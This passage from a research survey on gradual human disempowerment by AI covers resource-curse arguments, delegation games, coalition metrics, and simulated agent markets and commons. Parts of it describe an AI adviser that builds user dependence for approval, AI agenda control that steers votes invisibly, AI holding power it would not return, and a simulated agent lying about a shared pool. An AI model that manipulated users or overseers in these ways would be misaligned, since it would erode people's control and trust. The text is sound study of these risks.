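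Norway escaped the curse without any such threat, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. This evidence is less reassuring about AI in the United States and Europe than it first appears, because Norway still gets about 70% of its government revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials and workers. Its experience shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but not whether voters would keep control if the state no longer needed their taxes or work.

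Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger curse than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop industries that employ people, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. AI keeps improving, and it could replace the soldiers and officials whom even an oil state needs. AI surveillance could also detect a revolt before it became dangerous, which would give an autocrat in Oman's position less reason to be generous.

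Other differences make the comparison less alarming. An oil state can sell abroad without needing its own people as customers, whereas many AI companies sell to businesses that still depend on households. Drago and Laine accept this for the early stages but expect automated companies to trade more and more with one another. The evidence for the resource curse may also exaggerate the effect of oil, since bad government may keep a country's other industries from growing and leave it dependent on oil. Some readers of the essays objected that AI, unlike oil, might act on goals of its own. The reply was that only the incentives are similar.

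Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. If that share rose towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, they would conclude that the curse was taking hold. The share must be interpreted with care, because countries with similar shares can be governed very differently. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. The measure might still give early warning, because a state can come to depend on one industry well before that industry dominates the economy. In 1900, nitrate and iodine made up 14% of Chile's economy but half of its government's revenue.

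### The economists' agenda and the question of ownership

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Three of them, growth, innovation and the distribution of income, are standard subjects in economics. The others are geoeconomics, the flow of information, safety, human well-being, the transition itself and decision-making power, which is the most closely related to human influence. The same three economists edited *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies whose subjects include displaced workers and the concentration of power. The agenda and the volume show that prominent economists now take very capable AI seriously, but most of the nine challenges can be studied without asking whether people could lose control of their institutions.

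*The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2*, a collection from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, comes closer to the rentier problem. In it, Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue for preserving governments' ability to raise money so they can support displaced workers and keep essential services running. Having that money would allow a state to help people but wouldn't necessarily give it a reason to.

The clearest new programme of 2026 is the political economy strand of Longview Philanthropy's funding call. Longview includes an "intelligence resource curse" among its concerns and invites models, data and designs for sturdier institutions. It also wants alternatives to nationalising AI. It thinks governments might attempt nationalisation after a sudden economic shock, which could itself concentrate power. The call closed in July, so it is too early to tell what the research will find.

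In *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* (2025), Raymond Douglas criticises existing models for tending to take property rights for granted, and this criticism applies to both of the main wage models. Korinek and Suh's baseline has a single representative household that owns all the labour and capital. Wages can collapse in such a model without anyone going hungry, because the household still receives the income from capital. Restrepo similarly reassures readers about land and other scarce resources by saying that "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

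Households' share of income can depend far more on how quickly they lose ownership of machines than on anything in the wage models. If households own 60% of the 9,900 machines in the last row of the table, they receive about 60% of all income, including wages, so the fall in labour's share to 1% has done them little harm. But if they then lose 5% of their remaining ownership every year, through confiscation, fraud or rules that favour insiders, after 50 years they own less than 5% of the machines and receive about 5.6% of income. This is relative disempowerment, because their income is still more than five times their wages.

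Korinek and Stiglitz partly relaxed the assumption, because in their long-run scenario no human owns the AI systems that make necessities unaffordable. Rising prices could shrink the human population without famine, because people might decide they couldn't afford to raise children. One remedy they suggested was to forbid people from selling their land and energy rights, which would create a kind of human "reservation". They acknowledged that this would work only if the AI systems respected the rule.

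Acemoglu and Robinson's theory goes further in another respect, because the rich can lose their property in a revolution or to voters who raise taxes. No model seems to combine such conflicts with full automation. Douglas suggests starting with historical cases in which property, currencies or legal rights became unstable, then trying to model them formally. In a combined model, the annual loss would result from the conflicts instead of being set at 5% by assumption. It might stay close to zero while courts and police forces depended on people, and rise as those institutions automated.

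## What can mathematical and agent-based models show?

The wage models describe what people would earn, while several other models deal directly with how firms, committees and individuals come to hand over their decisions. Most of these other models are simple enough to check partly by hand, which makes it easier to see how much a result depends on its assumptions.

### Why firms might delegate even if all of them lost by it

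The simplest model is a game between n competing firms. A firm that hands its decisions to AI gains b. It also causes a loss of c, which all n firms share equally, perhaps because each handover leaves fewer people in the industry who can spot mistakes. The firm bears only c/n of the loss it causes, so it delegates whenever

b > c/n.

With n = 100, b = 1 and c = 20, a firm gains 1 and loses 0.2 by delegating, so all 100 firms delegate. Each firm then loses 0.2 for every firm that delegates, or 20 in total, and ends up 19 worse off than if none had delegated. A firm that held back alone would do even worse, because it would give up its gain of 1 and still lose 19.8 from the others' delegating.

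This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off, and it puts numbers on Critch's story about the boards that stopped meeting. But the size of the loss is an assumption. If c were 0.5, all the firms would still delegate and each would end up 0.5 better off. The game shows why firms would ignore a shared loss, but it doesn't show that there is one. It also assumes that the firms bear the whole loss. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, much of it would fall on workers and citizens, which would give firms even less reason not to delegate.

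An agreement would not need to include everyone. If six of the 100 firms bound themselves not to delegate, each would give up 1 and avoid 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, so they would gain even if the other 94 kept delegating. However, each of the six would do even better by leaving while the others stayed. The economist Mancur Olson called this the free-rider problem and concluded that large groups need some form of compulsion. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) also describes two findings that are more hopeful. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments showed that cooperation can survive when the same players meet repeatedly, and Elinor Ostrom found that real groups often cooperate when their members can talk to one another. A game with one round and no communication leaves out both possibilities.

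Firms may also decide whether to delegate based on how many others have. If one of 100 firms delegates regardless, a second delegates once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on, then all 100 end up delegating. But if the second firm waits for two others, only the first delegates. Two almost identical industries can therefore end up at opposite extremes, and a survey of firms' average willingness to delegate would not predict which extreme each industry reaches.

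Hila's own model follows individual users as they move between five strategies, from examining everything the AI produces to accepting it by default. They switch according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. People who mainly want more output tend to trust the system early and check little, so they find few errors and go on trusting it. Hila argues that many such choices together create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers everyone's standards of evidence. The model has no measured rates of switching, so it can't predict how many people would end up trusting the system with little checking.

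A model of one industry can show more specifically when wider use of AI does harm. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) modelled an electrical grid in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They found that the spread of AI could make the grid less efficient if enough participants used AI, nothing constrained their choices, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. A grid operator can check those conditions more easily than anyone can estimate c for a whole economy.

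### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to measure who has the power to decide. A decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

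They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people could lose control. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

The following example does not come from Moon and Boudreaux. A five-seat committee decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal coalition, and ten such coalitions are possible. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

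| AI seats | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AIs hold two of the five seats, no coalition can decide without a person, and the three people can decide anything by agreeing among themselves. When AIs hold three seats, they can decide without any person, and the two remaining people cannot decide anything without AI support. Each seat that goes to an AI lowers the human share by 20 percentage points, but the power to decide alone moves from people to AIs entirely with the third seat.

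Disenfranchisement, by contrast, would show up in the size of the minimal coalitions but not in whether their members are human. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, all its coalitions still consist of humans, but two people can now make decisions that used to take three.

Agenda control can leave all three metrics unchanged. Suppose five people must choose between plans A, B and C, and an AI assistant sets the order of the votes. Two members rank the plans A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. If members always vote for the plan they prefer, A beats B 3–2, B beats C 4–1, and C beats A 3–2. To get A, the assistant holds the vote between B and C first, and A then beats the winner, B. It could get B or C by starting with a different pair. The assistant has no vote, and all ten minimal coalitions consist of people.

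Economists studied this kind of power before AI assistants existed. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002) examined a procedure in which people take turns making proposals and each successful proposal replaces the last. They showed that, for some common kinds of policy choice, the last proposer is effectively a dictator under a variety of conditions, including when enough people get a chance to propose. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) considered an agenda setter who, like the assistant, has no vote, and assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. That is rarely true of a real committee, though an assistant that has read years of its members' messages might know their preferences better than a human chair would.

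The mathematics behind agenda control is therefore well developed, but it is uncertain how often AI systems will control agendas and whether people will still be able to add their own options. Boudreaux calls this route "practically invisible" in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), because people would not know about the options the AI had left out.

Counting coalitions also leaves out how members vote. A standard measure of voting power, which *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) discusses, is the probability that a member's vote determines the outcome. If five people each vote yes or no at random, that probability is 37.5% for each of them. If two of the seats instead go to copies of the same AI model that always vote alike, the pair determines the outcome unless all three people agree. The pair's probability is therefore 75%, and each person's drops to 25%. The table doesn't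 show this change, because people are still present in every coalition. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, an early RAND paper, Coleman (1968) cautioned that the power the rules give people is useful for predicting behaviour but not sufficient on its own.

Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of lost agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A committee with three AI seats has not reached that state, because nine mixed coalitions can still decide. It would do so if the rules changed so that every decision required the agreement of all three AI members and nobody else. But the definition does not specify who belongs to the coalition. A human dictator would meet it, and so would five people who must decide everything unanimously. An observer would also have to track who is in the coalition to know whether people were losing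 power to AI, losing it to other people, or sharing it equally.

The definition also doesn't explain why the end state would be permanent. Boudreaux gives three reasons: the AI systems would have to decide to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These are plausible, but they depend on skills and costs, which the coalition metrics do not measure.

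As of June 2026, Boudreaux and his colleagues were still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model to new AI systems. One difficulty will be deciding who counts as a member of a coalition. If a minister signs whatever an AI system drafts, she is formally a member and the system is not. Auditors would need to know how often she changes the drafts and how much time she has to read them. Boudreaux suggests tracking both kinds of information, along with how wide the AI's authority is.

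### Why threatened groups may not unite

A majority of people can still lose control if they don't act together. In 2023, Peter Park and Max Tegmark modelled this problem in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. Some people in their model are already losing out to AI, and others will lose out later. The two groups have a better chance of resisting if they work together, but those who are safe for now have to make a sacrifice today to help.

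Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI is replacing illustrators now and will replace accountants later. The accountants will lose 10 if the process continues. If they help the illustrators, they give up 2 and raise the chance of stopping the process from 10% to 50%. That increase is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to them, so they help. They don't help if they value future losses at only 40% of present ones, because the benefit falls to 1.6. They also don't help if they expect to raise the chance of success only to 20%, or if they think there is only a 30% chance that AI will ever threaten them.

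Park and Tegmark similarly predict that solidarity depends on whether the later victims recognise the threat, care about the future and believe that resistance can work. The model therefore shows how people's expectations could raise or lower the strength of resistance, which was fixed in the earlier model of Jedlička's argument. A company could also exploit the division by paying the accountants to stay out. In the example, helping leaves them 2 better off, so any payment above 2 would persuade them.

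Park and Tegmark report preliminary support for their predictions from history, which is weaker evidence than estimating the model's numbers from data. Historical cases of solidarity are easy to find in hindsight, so a fair test would also need cases where groups saw a common threat but failed to unite. Treating all accountants as one decision-maker also ignores that each would prefer the others to bear the burden, just as each of the six firms would prefer to leave the agreement.

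### When delegation helps a group

Delegation can also make cooperation easier. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) simulates players who follow simple rules. This method is close to agent-based modelling, in which a researcher gives many simulated individuals rules of behaviour and observes the collective result.

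Six players start with 40 units each and play for ten rounds. In each round, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 by the end, everyone keeps their remaining units. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose them. This creates a dilemma because each player would like the others to contribute.

The players come from a population of 100, and each uses one of five strategies. Three always contribute the same amount (0, 2 or 4). The fourth gives more when others have given more, and the fifth gives more when others have given less. People tend to copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

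People who play for themselves may make a mistake in any round. Agents play exactly as instructed, so people who delegate can make a mistake only beforehand, by choosing the wrong ready-made agent or entering a wrong setting when they program their own. All three kinds of mistake make groups less successful, but mistakes often do less damage when people delegate. Groups that choose ready-made agents reach the target more often than groups that play directly, as long as the probability of a mistake is below about 45%. For groups that program their own agents, the limit is about 16%.

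When delegation is optional, it becomes the more common choice in the long run if the mistake rate is below about 38% for ready-made agents or 9% for programmed ones. The main reason is that even occasional mistakes during play help the strategy of contributing nothing to spread.

Much of this advantage probably comes from how many chances people have to make a mistake. Six people who play directly make 60 decisions. If they choose ready-made agents they make six, and if they program agents with four settings each they make 24. With a 5% chance of a mistake each time, the probability that nobody makes one is

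- 0.95^60 = 5% when people play directly,
- 0.95^24 = 29% when they program agents,
- 0.95^6 = 74% when they choose ready-made agents.

A person who could correct an earlier mistake, or an agent that sometimes misread its instructions, would narrow the gap.

Terrucha and colleagues took the rules from earlier experiments with people so that they could compare results, but they did not use those experiments to estimate the probability of a mistake. The model's prediction in favour of ready-made agents also conflicts with an earlier experiment, in which participants said they would rather delegate again if they could program the agent themselves.

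*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence. In experiments with the same kind of game, groups did better when they delegated to agents, whether they chose the agents or programmed them. People also bargained more fairly through an agent. A likely explanation is that delegating commits people to a plan, so they can't react in anger halfway through.

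In one experiment, some participants gained much more than others, and most said they would prefer to play for themselves. Other experiments found that people were more dishonest when they delegated, particularly when they could get an agent to cheat without telling it to. People also cooperate less with machines than with one another and may exploit machines that always cooperate. Han and colleagues want researchers to test the evolutionary models against further experiments, which is feasible because such games are short.

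These results are compatible with the game between firms. The agents in Terrucha and colleagues' model follow a plan that a person chose, and the person keeps the winnings. People don't get worse at playing without the agent, and the agents never influence what people want. The model is therefore good evidence that delegation can strengthen a commitment, but it can't show whether people keep their influence after years of delegating.

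### An adviser that benefits from dependence

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes simulations in which an AI system suggests whatever action it estimates to be most valuable and slightly nudges the person towards it. People could lose many of their options this way, even though the system was trying to help. They kept their options in a version that penalised suggestions for reducing their future agency.

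Adam Oberman's model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* adds a motive. Its adviser can only talk, and it earns approval from the person it advises. Let r be the person's reliance, the fraction of the time they do what the adviser recommends. It changes from one round to the next according to

r(next) = (1 − d) × r + h × (1 − r),

where h measures how much a message encourages dependence and d how quickly reliance fades. If h is 10% and nothing fades, reliance grows from zero to 65% in ten rounds. If d is also 10%, it levels off at 50%.

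In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. In Oberman's example, the second answer earns 0.1 units less approval in that round. Starting from no reliance, it raises reliance, r, by 0.01. People who rely on the adviser more rate it more highly, so the adviser earns an extra 0.01 units of approval in every later round. It values each round 5% less than the one before.

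In a session of 15 rounds, there are 14 later rounds in which to recover the cost. The extra approval is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^14) = 0.097,

which is less than 0.1, so the adviser always gives the helpful answer. One more round raises the total to 0.102, and building dependence becomes worthwhile. In a relationship with no time limit, the same adviser would keep building dependence until the person followed it about 47% of the time. If it valued each round only 1% less than the last, it would continue to about 90%.

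The result shows that the same system can behave differently in short and long sessions, so a brief test before release could miss the problem. The exact switch at 16 rounds has no wider significance, because Oberman chose the numbers. If the cost were 0.05 instead of 0.1, building dependence would be worthwhile in any session of at least seven rounds.

Oberman compares two safeguards. A cap on reliance limits how much control people can lose from then on, but below the cap the adviser still has an incentive to build dependence. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes that incentive if each session starts with no reliance, but people who already trust the adviser may start the next session with high reliance. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of earlier bad advice, and both reduce the benefit of a good adviser that knows its user.

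He calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". It leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who sees the recommended turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. It also assumes that people's skills stay the same, but a driver may forget the way after a year of following directions, and wiping the adviser's memory wouldn't restore that knowledge. The guarantees cover only one relationship at a time. Across a society, the officials who set and enforce a cap may themselves rely on the advisers it is meant to limit.

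### A model of declining institutions

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* models the loss of skill that Oberman leaves out, for institutions rather than individuals. In simplified notation, an institution's capacity to question and change AI decisions follows

C(next) = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U),

where D is the share of decisions it delegates and U is 1 in years when its capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more, so it loses capacity faster. The paper estimates that institutions would pass a point of no return after about 18 years. Procedures for challenging AI decisions would delay this to about 25 years, and separately protected budgets for prevention to about 38.

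These dates look more precise than the model justifies, because the equation has no term for rebuilding capacity. It can stay level or fall, but never rise, so the model assumes a good deal of the irreversibility it is supposed to explain. An institution that delegates everything and leaves its own skills unused loses 17% of its capacity a year. If it also recruited and trained enough people to add 10% of its original capacity each year, it would settle at

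10% / 0.17 = 59%

instead of falling towards zero. A defender could reply that competition for money would stop the recruitment. That may be true, but it is a claim about budgets, and researchers would have to test it separately.

The rates of 8% and 9% also need checking. The paper takes them from earlier research and describes a comparison with historical data from institutions, so it does more to connect its model to evidence than most of this work. But one source it cites for the loss of skills is "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", and one it cites for the loss of institutional capability is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Judging by their titles, neither seems to measure how quickly a ministry loses expertise.

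A ministry could collect better figures by testing its staff on the same cases every year and recording how many faulty AI decisions they catch and correct without help. If the rest of the model is right, capacity after five years would be 39% of its starting level without recruitment and 75% with it. Five years of such tests could therefore distinguish the two versions long before the 18 years were up.

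## What can simulated markets and societies of AI agents show?

In a mathematical model, the researcher specifies how every firm, official or adviser will behave. Researchers can instead use language models to generate the behaviour. They give each agent a role, some money and a list of possible actions, and record what the group does. These experiments can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to write into an equation, but it is often unclear why the agents acted as they did, or whether people would do the same.

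### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be built deliberately, for example to test agents safely, or may emerge unplanned as people and companies adopt agents. Sandbox economies also differ in how separate they are from the human economy. In a permeable one, events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

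A simulation on a university's computers is deliberate and almost sealed off from the real economy, but Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, a vast agent economy will emerge unplanned and mix freely with the human one. In the extreme case, AI agents would take part in ordinary markets, and a crisis among them could spread to people's savings and jobs. As a warning, the paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many researchers blame on automated trading.

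A separate currency for agents would make the boundary between their economy and the human one less permeable, because regulators could supervise the exchange of that currency for ordinary money. But no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is, and a bank that kept its agents inside a sealed market would give up deals that its rivals' agents could make outside. A completely sealed economy would also be useless. An agent economy can replace people's work only if its products reach people, so the openings that make it useful could also contribute to gradual disempowerment by weakening people's influence.

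### Who gains when agents bargain

Most experiments so far take place in small, sealed sandboxes. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was slightly more open because its agents traded real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained on the office messaging system without asking them to approve anything.

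The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and the staff handed over the goods.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (about 13% of the average price), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (about 12%). People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

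Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had found a similar gap in a simulation. They made nine older models bargain over 50 products, including cars and electronics, with every model playing both buyer and seller. The seller's model mattered more: changing it moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If real markets worked like this, a shop would gain more from a better agent than its customers would. But only the sellers knew the wholesale price, which may have made skill matter more for them, and Anthropic found nearly equal effects for buyers and sellers.

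Participants in Project Deal who were represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, without knowing which model had produced them. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. That may be right, but a sample of 28 is too small to tell whether people noticed nothing or noticed a little.

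People's instructions also mattered less than one might expect. Those who told their agents to bargain hard did no better, after adjusting for their higher asking prices. The choice of model therefore affected the price more than the owner's tactical advice. Owners would lose more influence if they could not choose the model.

However, everything an agent won in Project Deal went to a person. The experiment is evidence that AI could widen inequality between people, which is closer to power concentration than to everyone losing control.

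### When a market rewards speed

Agents can also change what businesses compete on. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent looked for a restaurant or building contractor that met a list of needs at the lowest price. The researchers compared the results with those of simple rules, such as picking the cheapest business with the right menu, and with the best possible set of purchases.

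When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, the stronger models did less well but still beat the cheapest-menu rule, which ignored needs such as parking. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

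The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was 4.5-fold in one of the milder cases.

In such a market, a restaurant would gain little from better food if its offer came third. Its owner would have a strong reason to let the fastest system make the offers and to remove any employee who slowed it down by checking them. This structural pressure to delegate would come from a quirk of the customers' agents that no customer wanted. The experiment did not show that this would happen, because its businesses could not learn from earlier sales or change their methods. A marketplace could also prevent a race to make the first offer by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together.

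### Whether groups can escape a bad situation

Raymond Douglas wanted to know whether groups of agents could escape an arrangement that harms them all. Researchers usually test this with a shared resource, such as a lake where the fish recover only if the group leaves enough of them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to one another was key to success.

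*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) added unequal power. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120. Taking $3 earns an agent $1 but reduces each agent's share of the remainder by 75 cents, so the taker gains 25 cents and the other three together lose $2.25. In one version all four agents are equal, while in another three "peasants" take their money first and a "king" can then take as much of the rest as it likes.

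Suppose each peasant takes $15, which would be sustainable if the king did the same. If the king instead takes 40% of what remains, the pool shrinks to $90 after one round and $54 after two, and collapses in the third. Kings using the model Llama 3.3 took 40% on average, and their pools lasted two rounds.

Borah tested 11 models, with five runs per model in each version. The share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower than among groups of equals when one agent moved last but had the same limit as the others, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower if the king could also lie about the size of the pool. Ignorance was not the main cause, as GPT-4o mini answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet its pools collapsed within two rounds under a king. But Borah's peasants couldn't talk, punish the king or form a coalition, so the experiment leaves out most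 of the ways real groups resist.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave agents more power to help themselves. Five agents fished a lake for 12 rounds and could write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. The table gives the share of 40 runs, spread over eight models, in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Exile by law did not count as starvation.

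| Condition | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, with extended reasoning | not tested | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, with 100 units in a common treasury | not tested | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, with one agent able to pass laws alone | not tested | 15.0% |

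Laws appeared to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for six comparisons. When fish were scarce, the lake could eventually support only four agents. Agents often proposed exiling someone, but laws that named the agent to be exiled passed only 1.6% of the time.

Agents' votes on a law depended heavily on how the ballot described it. In a controlled test, agents approved a removal 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately. They approved it 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. The gap remained even when agents could read the whole program. This resembles agenda control, since whoever writes the summary of a law can affect the result without having a vote. The experiment doesn't show whether human legislators would be as easy to steer.

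### What the agents stand for

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the agents represent. *Magentic Marketplace* and *Project Deal* study how AI agents themselves would trade. Their agents don't need to resemble people, but the results may go out of date when companies release new models. In other simulations the agents stand in for human workers, voters or shopkeepers, and the results are informative only if people would behave in much the same way.

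An experiment from a start-up illustrates the second problem. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal, where they earned wages, shopped and ran businesses. Most runs used one model, Qwen3.8-27B. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose to 4.62 times its former level but wages hardly changed, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%.

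Nobody in the town had lost a job to AI, although this looks like an economy that grows without its workers. Owners could raise wages and prices but rarely did. When 20 agents received 5,000 rupees each, they also spent only 3–4% of it, whereas human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. The money may have stayed with the businesses because these language models seldom use some of the actions available to them.

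Results also depended on how long the simulation ran and which model it used. After two simulated weeks, agents' wealth rankings had barely changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the starting order), but in the only 26-week run the correlation had fallen to 0.75. Switching models changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured; median wealth, for example, fell by 23%. The town also cannot show how ideas or norms spread, because about 95% of invitations to talk failed, mostly due to a limit on conversations that the researchers had set.

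Other studies have similar weaknesses. In Rehm's tests, adding one sentence could raise agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. An agent in *Project Deal* claimed to have been busy moving into a new home, presumably because it was imitating how people write online. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) notes that language models tend to reproduce typical human behaviour and miss much of the variation. Unusual people may matter a great deal to gradual disempowerment, since strikes and protests often begin with a few of them.

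A simulation without people also cannot measure how much influence people would lose. It can show that a market rewards speed or that a powerful member ruins a shared resource, but a researcher still has to argue that people in the same position would lose control.

### A direct test with people

No experiment described here tests whether people lose influence over a community when it stops needing their work. An experiment could test this with 80 small online towns, each with a mayor, two business owners and seven workers. All of them would be human, and their pay would depend partly on how well they do. Residents would elect the mayor every two weeks, owners could give the mayor money, and workers could strike.

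For the first five weeks, AI agents only help the workers. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. For the next five weeks, owners in a random half of the towns can replace workers with agents. The researchers top up the income of the other towns so that both halves are equally rich, which separates the effect of replacement from the effect of growth.

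Each week the mayor decides whether to build a park or a road. A coin toss determines which of the two earns the workers a bonus, and everyone learns the result. The workers' influence is then

P(park | workers gain from a park) − P(park | workers gain from a road).

If mayors build the park 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, workers' influence is 60 percentage points. If the figures become 55% and 45% after automation, workers' influence has fallen to 10 points. If it instead stays near 60 because workers still have the vote, that would count against the claim that replacing workers lowers people's influence.

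Forty towns making five decisions each would give 200 decisions per group. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of the influence measure would be about 7 points. Decisions in the same town would probably be similar, so the real error would be larger. The experiment could detect a fall in influence from 60 to 10 but might miss one from 60 to 50. Paying the 800 participants $15 a week would cost $120,000 in total.

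The answer would depend partly on how much the rules let owners give and how much a strike costs, so the researchers would have to vary both. Participants would also know that they could leave after ten weeks, so the game would be a poor test of permanent loss. But in a final stage, towns could vote to switch the agents off, and the researchers could see from the weekly decisions whether the workers' influence returned.

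Before recruiting anyone, researchers could run the same game with language models in all ten roles and publish the results as predictions. If the predictions matched what people did, cheap simulations could help choose which rules to test next. If the predictions were wrong, researchers would know how far to distrust similar simulations without human participants.

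## What do data on AI use reveal about human influence?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, researchers have to rely on records of how people already use AI, which AI companies, statistical agencies and universities are publishing in growing numbers. Together, these records give a fair idea of how much work people hand to AI, but much less information about whether people can still change the outcome.

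### How much people delegate

The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, is one of the most detailed data series on AI use. It uses Claude to sort anonymised conversations by task and by how the person and the AI divided the work. In the first edition, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), 57% of use was "augmentation", in which the person and Claude work on a task together. The other 43% was "automation", in which Claude does the task directly.

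A higher automation share doesn't necessarily mean that people have less influence. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) counts a conversation as automated whether the user just gives an instruction or keeps asking for changes. A user who asks the AI to revise an email four times until the tone is right is clearly in charge of the email, but the conversation still counts as automated.

The same edition has a more useful measure, a score from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides on its own. Translating a document scores low because the text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores higher because it leaves many choices open. Scores averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people left more decisions to Claude on the same kinds of task.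 For example, the typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. Among conversations with the same model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. A product's design may therefore change how much people delegate even when the AI is no more capable, though people who choose Claude Code may already want to delegate more.

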